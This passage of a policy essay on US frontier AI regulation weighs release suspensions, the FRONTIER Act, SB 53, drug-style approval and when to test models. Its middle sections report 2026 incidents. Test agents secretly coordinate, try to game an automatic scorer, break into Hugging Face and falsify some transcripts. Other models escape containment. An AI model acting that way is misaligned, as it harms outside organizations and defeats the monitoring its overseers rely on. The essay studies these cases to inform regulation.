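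AISI had already got past the safeguards of other companies' models, so unless the weakness in Anthropic's models was unusually serious, the reported reason could have justified suspending its competitors' models too. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so politics may have played a part, though the timing doesn't prove it. A government that believed a dangerous model was easy to misuse would also have had good reason to act quickly.

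The suspension is some evidence that the United States has the power to stop a release. It also strengthens the case for a statute that sets out when officials may do so, what they must show and how a company can appeal.

#### What the bills would change

The FRONTIER Act has several protections against abuse. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and publish the order. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days. At a hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

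But a company generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore delay a launch for up to 45 days, more than twice the length of Anthropic's suspension.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June suspension, because officials could avoid the clause by saying that they were acting on a lesser risk or to control exports. Anthropic's draft seems to close this gap with a broader ban on action by other agencies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause, though the concern behind it is reasonable.

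Favouritism is the opposite danger. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and issue orders under the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues describe a *New York Times* report that the department's agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure. This doesn't establish favouritism, but it shows why it would be useful to record who asked for a decision and why.

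A judge is better protected from political pressure than a Cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss. But a judge would take longer to act. Congress could let the Secretary stop a release for a week or two and require a judge to approve anything longer.

### Approval as for drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, is the fullest study of whether AI needs its own version of the Food and Drug Administration. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must complete a minimum amount of experimentation and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results.

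The main advantage of requiring approval is that it puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker with weak evidence can't sell its drug, so it pays for better trials. The regulator also sees data from every company and can learn which tests predict trouble. Current laws don't give AI developers a strong reason to build realistic grid tests, but an approval requirement would.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

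- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same, while a model can gain new tools and extra training every month. A regulator that approved the model in March would have to decide whether the April version was a new product.
- Nobody knows the probabilities of the worst harms, or even what all those harms might be. A trial can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but there is no comparable group of blackouts from which to estimate the risk of another.
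- The danger can spread to people who never used the product. Drug trials mostly study the patients who take the drug.
- Responsibility is divided among the company that trains the model, those that adapt it and those that build applications on it. An approval given to the first company says little about what the others will do.

These objections are strongest against a rule that requires proof that every frontier model is safe. They apply less to a narrower rule that requires approval only after a model has shown a specified ability, such as taking over simulated industrial controllers. The regulator would then decide on safeguards and access, which are easier to specify than a model's overall safety.

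Even the narrower rule would need a good test. AISI and the other testers haven't reported using substation equipment, so a regulator starting in early 2027 would have to rely largely on simulated office networks. It might approve a model that was dangerous to the grid and reject one that wasn't. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that better evaluation methods and experience with lighter regulation could make approval more workable later. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would follow roughly that order, with compulsory testing first and a plan for permanent oversight afterwards.

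### What would be left to the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the Act targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules.

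The ban covers any requirement for outside certification or approval before release, so it would cover a state approval system. It is less clear whether a state could order developers to test their own models for the ability to attack a power grid. Such a law might survive because it would not require disclosure, auditors or incident reports, but without these the state would have little way to find out whether developers had obeyed it.

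Industry groups want one national rule. Their best-known figure is an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in judging the cost of a few nearly identical rules for the largest developers.

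Geography is a better argument for national rules on grid attacks. A blackout can cross state lines, as the one in 2003 did, and no state has an agency like the NSA. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad limits on state law, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. He worries that a freeze on state laws would keep states from responding to new dangers. The freeze in the June draft would have lasted three years, but the limits in the introduced bill have no expiry date.

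The White House can also act against state bills without a federal law, as it did with Fiefia's own frontier AI bill. After the bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, the administration wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 and called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate and that Fiefia plans to bring it back.

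### Prospects from January 2027

Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Representative Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In an outline dated 19 November, she replaced its limits on state law with a "federal floor", which would let states keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that she had not published the new text. Lau and colleagues add that her version would expand incident reporting and that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

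If federal law set only a minimum, Illinois could keep its audits and another state could require tests on simulated substations. But somebody would have to decide which rules are stricter. A state that demanded 300 test runs but no outside verifier might be stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democrats in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also wants Congress to pass his kill-switch bill before the current session ends. So the House could soon be considering several competing proposals for who should test models and who may stop a release.

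The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

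Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But that is far fewer than 31, and joining a caucus doesn't commit anyone to vote for a government veto over releases. A law that Trump would sign is therefore more likely to require outside checks and grant an emergency power than to require approval of every model. His June order ruled out compulsory licensing, though the suspension that month suggests that his administration doesn't object in principle to stopping a particular model.

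## Is release the right moment to require the tests?

The weeks before release are a good time to test what customers and attackers could do with a model. But tests run then cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, while the developer is training, testing or using the model internally, and they cannot show what people will be able to do with it a year after release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but that a frontier model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Someone might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or it might pursue a goal nobody gave it, even during training. Theft is especially hard to undo, and it remains possible as long as the weights exist, even if the developer stops using the model.

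METR still thought that testing before release was probably necessary. It also wanted developers to test earlier, at the latest before their own staff used a model widely, and to secure a model's weights before building a stronger model. METR was warning about what could happen, but a year and a half later its staff were investigating a real case.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave several models a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

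Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

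OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model the company never intended to release. In May, agents started leaving each other messages during training, and later that month one team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realize what the agents were doing, and testing resumed. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers, and its monitors weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

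The outside investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They used AI tools to read most of the transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. But OpenAI accepted their count of the attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

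Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions. Models from Meta and Google reportedly did the same in tests run by Irregular, the company that later examined GPT-6 Astra.

A law that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company had no plans to release it. More testing might not have helped either, because the test itself gave the agents a reason to attack. Conditions that bring out a model's full ability, such as very hard tasks and switched-off safeguards, also make an escape more likely. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding systems by a factor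 of more than 100.

None of these agents is known to have attacked a power grid. But a developer that tests whether a model can take over substations gives similar agents a more dangerous task. If an agent escapes the test environment while stuck on a simulated controller, it might look for a real controller.

Training carries the same risk. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, a model in training got limited internet access through a network configuration flaw. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In early September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

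### What the law means by "deploy"

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. According to AGORA's copy of the act, supplying it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same definition.

Because of the exception for evaluation, a dangerous model can leave the developer's systems before any public report is due. METR (2026) disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys in March. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes whoever stole it didn't reach its most sensitive data. But METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to versions without the usual safeguards, so a testing law has to address security at the testers as well as at the developer.

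#### The developer's own use

Both texts add duties for models that a company uses internally. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't request these summaries under the state's public records law.

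The FRONTIER Act is somewhat stricter. It drops the word "extensively", and a developer needs the Under Secretary's agreement to replace the three-month schedule. The licensed verifiers who assess the largest developers must also consider internal use.

Neither text defines internal use, so a developer could argue that running a model through a test isn't "use". *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and EU law, shows how narrowly a developer may read the duty. Its assessment process covers models released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. SB 53 gives that risk as one example, but an employee could also use an unreleased model to attack a utility.

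#### Thefts and escapes

SB 53 generally requires developers to report theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a model in March and use it against a power company in December, and the developer might not have to send California an incident report in between. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of when the developer has good reason to believe the theft happened. The same deadline would apply to a "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define but that plausibly describes the Hugging Face attack.

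California might have been entitled to a report of that attack under SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The clause has an exception for tests meant to provoke deception, but it may not apply because ExploitGym measures hacking. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The report would have been confidential, and Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

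### What counts as a substantial modification

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model but doesn't define the term. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are publishing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers retrain the model. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

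This definition could cover a change that SB 53 probably misses. Suppose a developer gives a model to 20 trusted partners and later offers the same model to the public. Giving it to the partners already counts as deployment, so the developer must report then. SB 53 doesn't clearly require another report for the public release, because the model hasn't changed. The FRONTIER Act might, because the deployment has. But the definition may not cover extra training that makes a model better at attacking industrial controllers, since that training may not change how the developer deploys the model. The Under Secretary's criteria would have to cover such training.

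Both definitions also apply only when the developer changes something. If outsiders build better attack tools around an old model, neither text requires the developer to publish a new report.

### Tests during training

A law could require tests at set points in training. Companies have already promised something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that their policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework called for tests at least every time "effective" training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing.

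Testing at each doubling of computing leaves long gaps near the end of training, because each doubling uses as much computing as everything before it. In a run that takes 100 days at a steady speed, the last two tests would fall on day 50 and day 100. The model could become dangerous on day 55, and nobody would test for this until training had finished. Monthly tests would shorten the gap but interrupt training more often. A single early test would have been a poor safeguard in OpenAI's case, because unauthorized communication between agents became more common as training went on.

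On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

That measure has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence of whether a model could attack a substation, so developers could at most use it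 to decide when to run a more specific test.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Ideally each document would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each document, and any of them could veto the run.

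A veto before training could prevent a dangerous model from existing, which a test at release can't do. But the model can't be tested before it exists, so the case for training it has to rest on earlier versions, forecasts and how well the developer can contain the new model. The people with the veto would also work for the company that wants the model. A legislature could require the company to send its written case to a regulator as well, but the regulator would need staff who could judge it quickly, because an expensive computing cluster might sit idle during the review.

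The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

### Checks before internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing companies' own use of their models, recommended testing a model before anyone uses it internally, to see whether it schemes and whether its developer can control it. This can give much earlier warning than a release test, because companies often use their strongest models for months before releasing them, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

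OpenAI has moved toward requiring safety checks before internal use as well as before release. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and also during development only for those rated Critical. A High model that the company did not release could therefore go without them. In September 2026 OpenAI described a compulsory test of Astra's behaviour before wider internal use. By November it required a safety review before any model moved from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

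These are OpenAI's own rules, which it can change. SB 1047 would have required tests before a developer used a model, even internally, for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The drawback of testing before internal use is that the company's engineers, including those who work on security, have to wait for a tool they want.

### Rules for testing safely

Laws could also regulate how developers run dangerous tests, much as governments regulate laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, but not how they keep an agent inside a test environment.

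A containment standard might include measures like those OpenAI has adopted since July. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, so that staff can find weak points first. It expects staff who receive the most serious kind of alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

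The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that spends $1 million on computing for its tests would pay about $200,000 more. Isolation can also make a test less realistic, because human attackers can download tools and look things up. Simulating the internet, as AISI has done, avoids some of this problem but takes more work.

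With very little effort, testers could remove tasks they know to be impossible and give the agent credit for reporting that it can't finish a task. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed on their main message board.

### Staged release and repeat tests

A developer can release a model to a small group first and widen access as evidence accumulates, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and Astra. If something goes wrong, fewer people have the model and the developer knows who they are.

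But a small trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000. If 100 partners each run 100 sessions, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 10 percent. In a million public sessions, it would almost certainly appear. Trusted partners also don't behave like criminals, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards resist attack. Meanwhile, utilities outside the first group have to wait, as Duke Energy did.

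Repeat tests deal with dangers that develop after release. A law could require one every six months, and sooner if new tools, cheaper computing or a real attack suggested that the last result was out of date. The FRONTIER Act's half-yearly verifier reports come closest to this, but the verifiers don't necessarily retest each model. SB 53 doesn't require new tests of an unchanged model.

Repeat tests are cheaper than the first round because the developer has already built the simulations. They are most useful for hosted models, which the developer can still restrict after release.

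### The case against earlier checks

Developers train many experimental models that never reach a customer. If each needed the full examination that Astra received, engineers would spend much of their time testing models that the company was about to discard. OpenAI says that tightening security in its research environments has already brought "great cost and delays". These affected safety research too, and OpenAI had to give it priority when moving work to the more secure systems. OpenAI argues for common standards because a company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its rivals.

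Early tests also reveal less about the product. An unfinished model may fail at a task that it will manage after another month of training, and its behaviour without the usual safeguards may not match what customers will see. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured shows how misleading such tests could be. A developer might also treat an early pass as a reason to test less thoroughly later.

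These are good reasons to keep the full examination for the finished model, when testers can also try to defeat its safeguards, but weaker reasons to skip earlier tests. A test during training has to establish whether the developer can safely continue on its current network with its current monitoring, so the right model to test is the unfinished one, with whatever protections it has at the time.

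The burden would be smaller if the law required only a short screening test during training and before internal use. If the model showed little hacking ability, the developer could continue as before. If it could break out of ordinary systems, the developer would need to contain it more securely before testing it on anything like a power grid.
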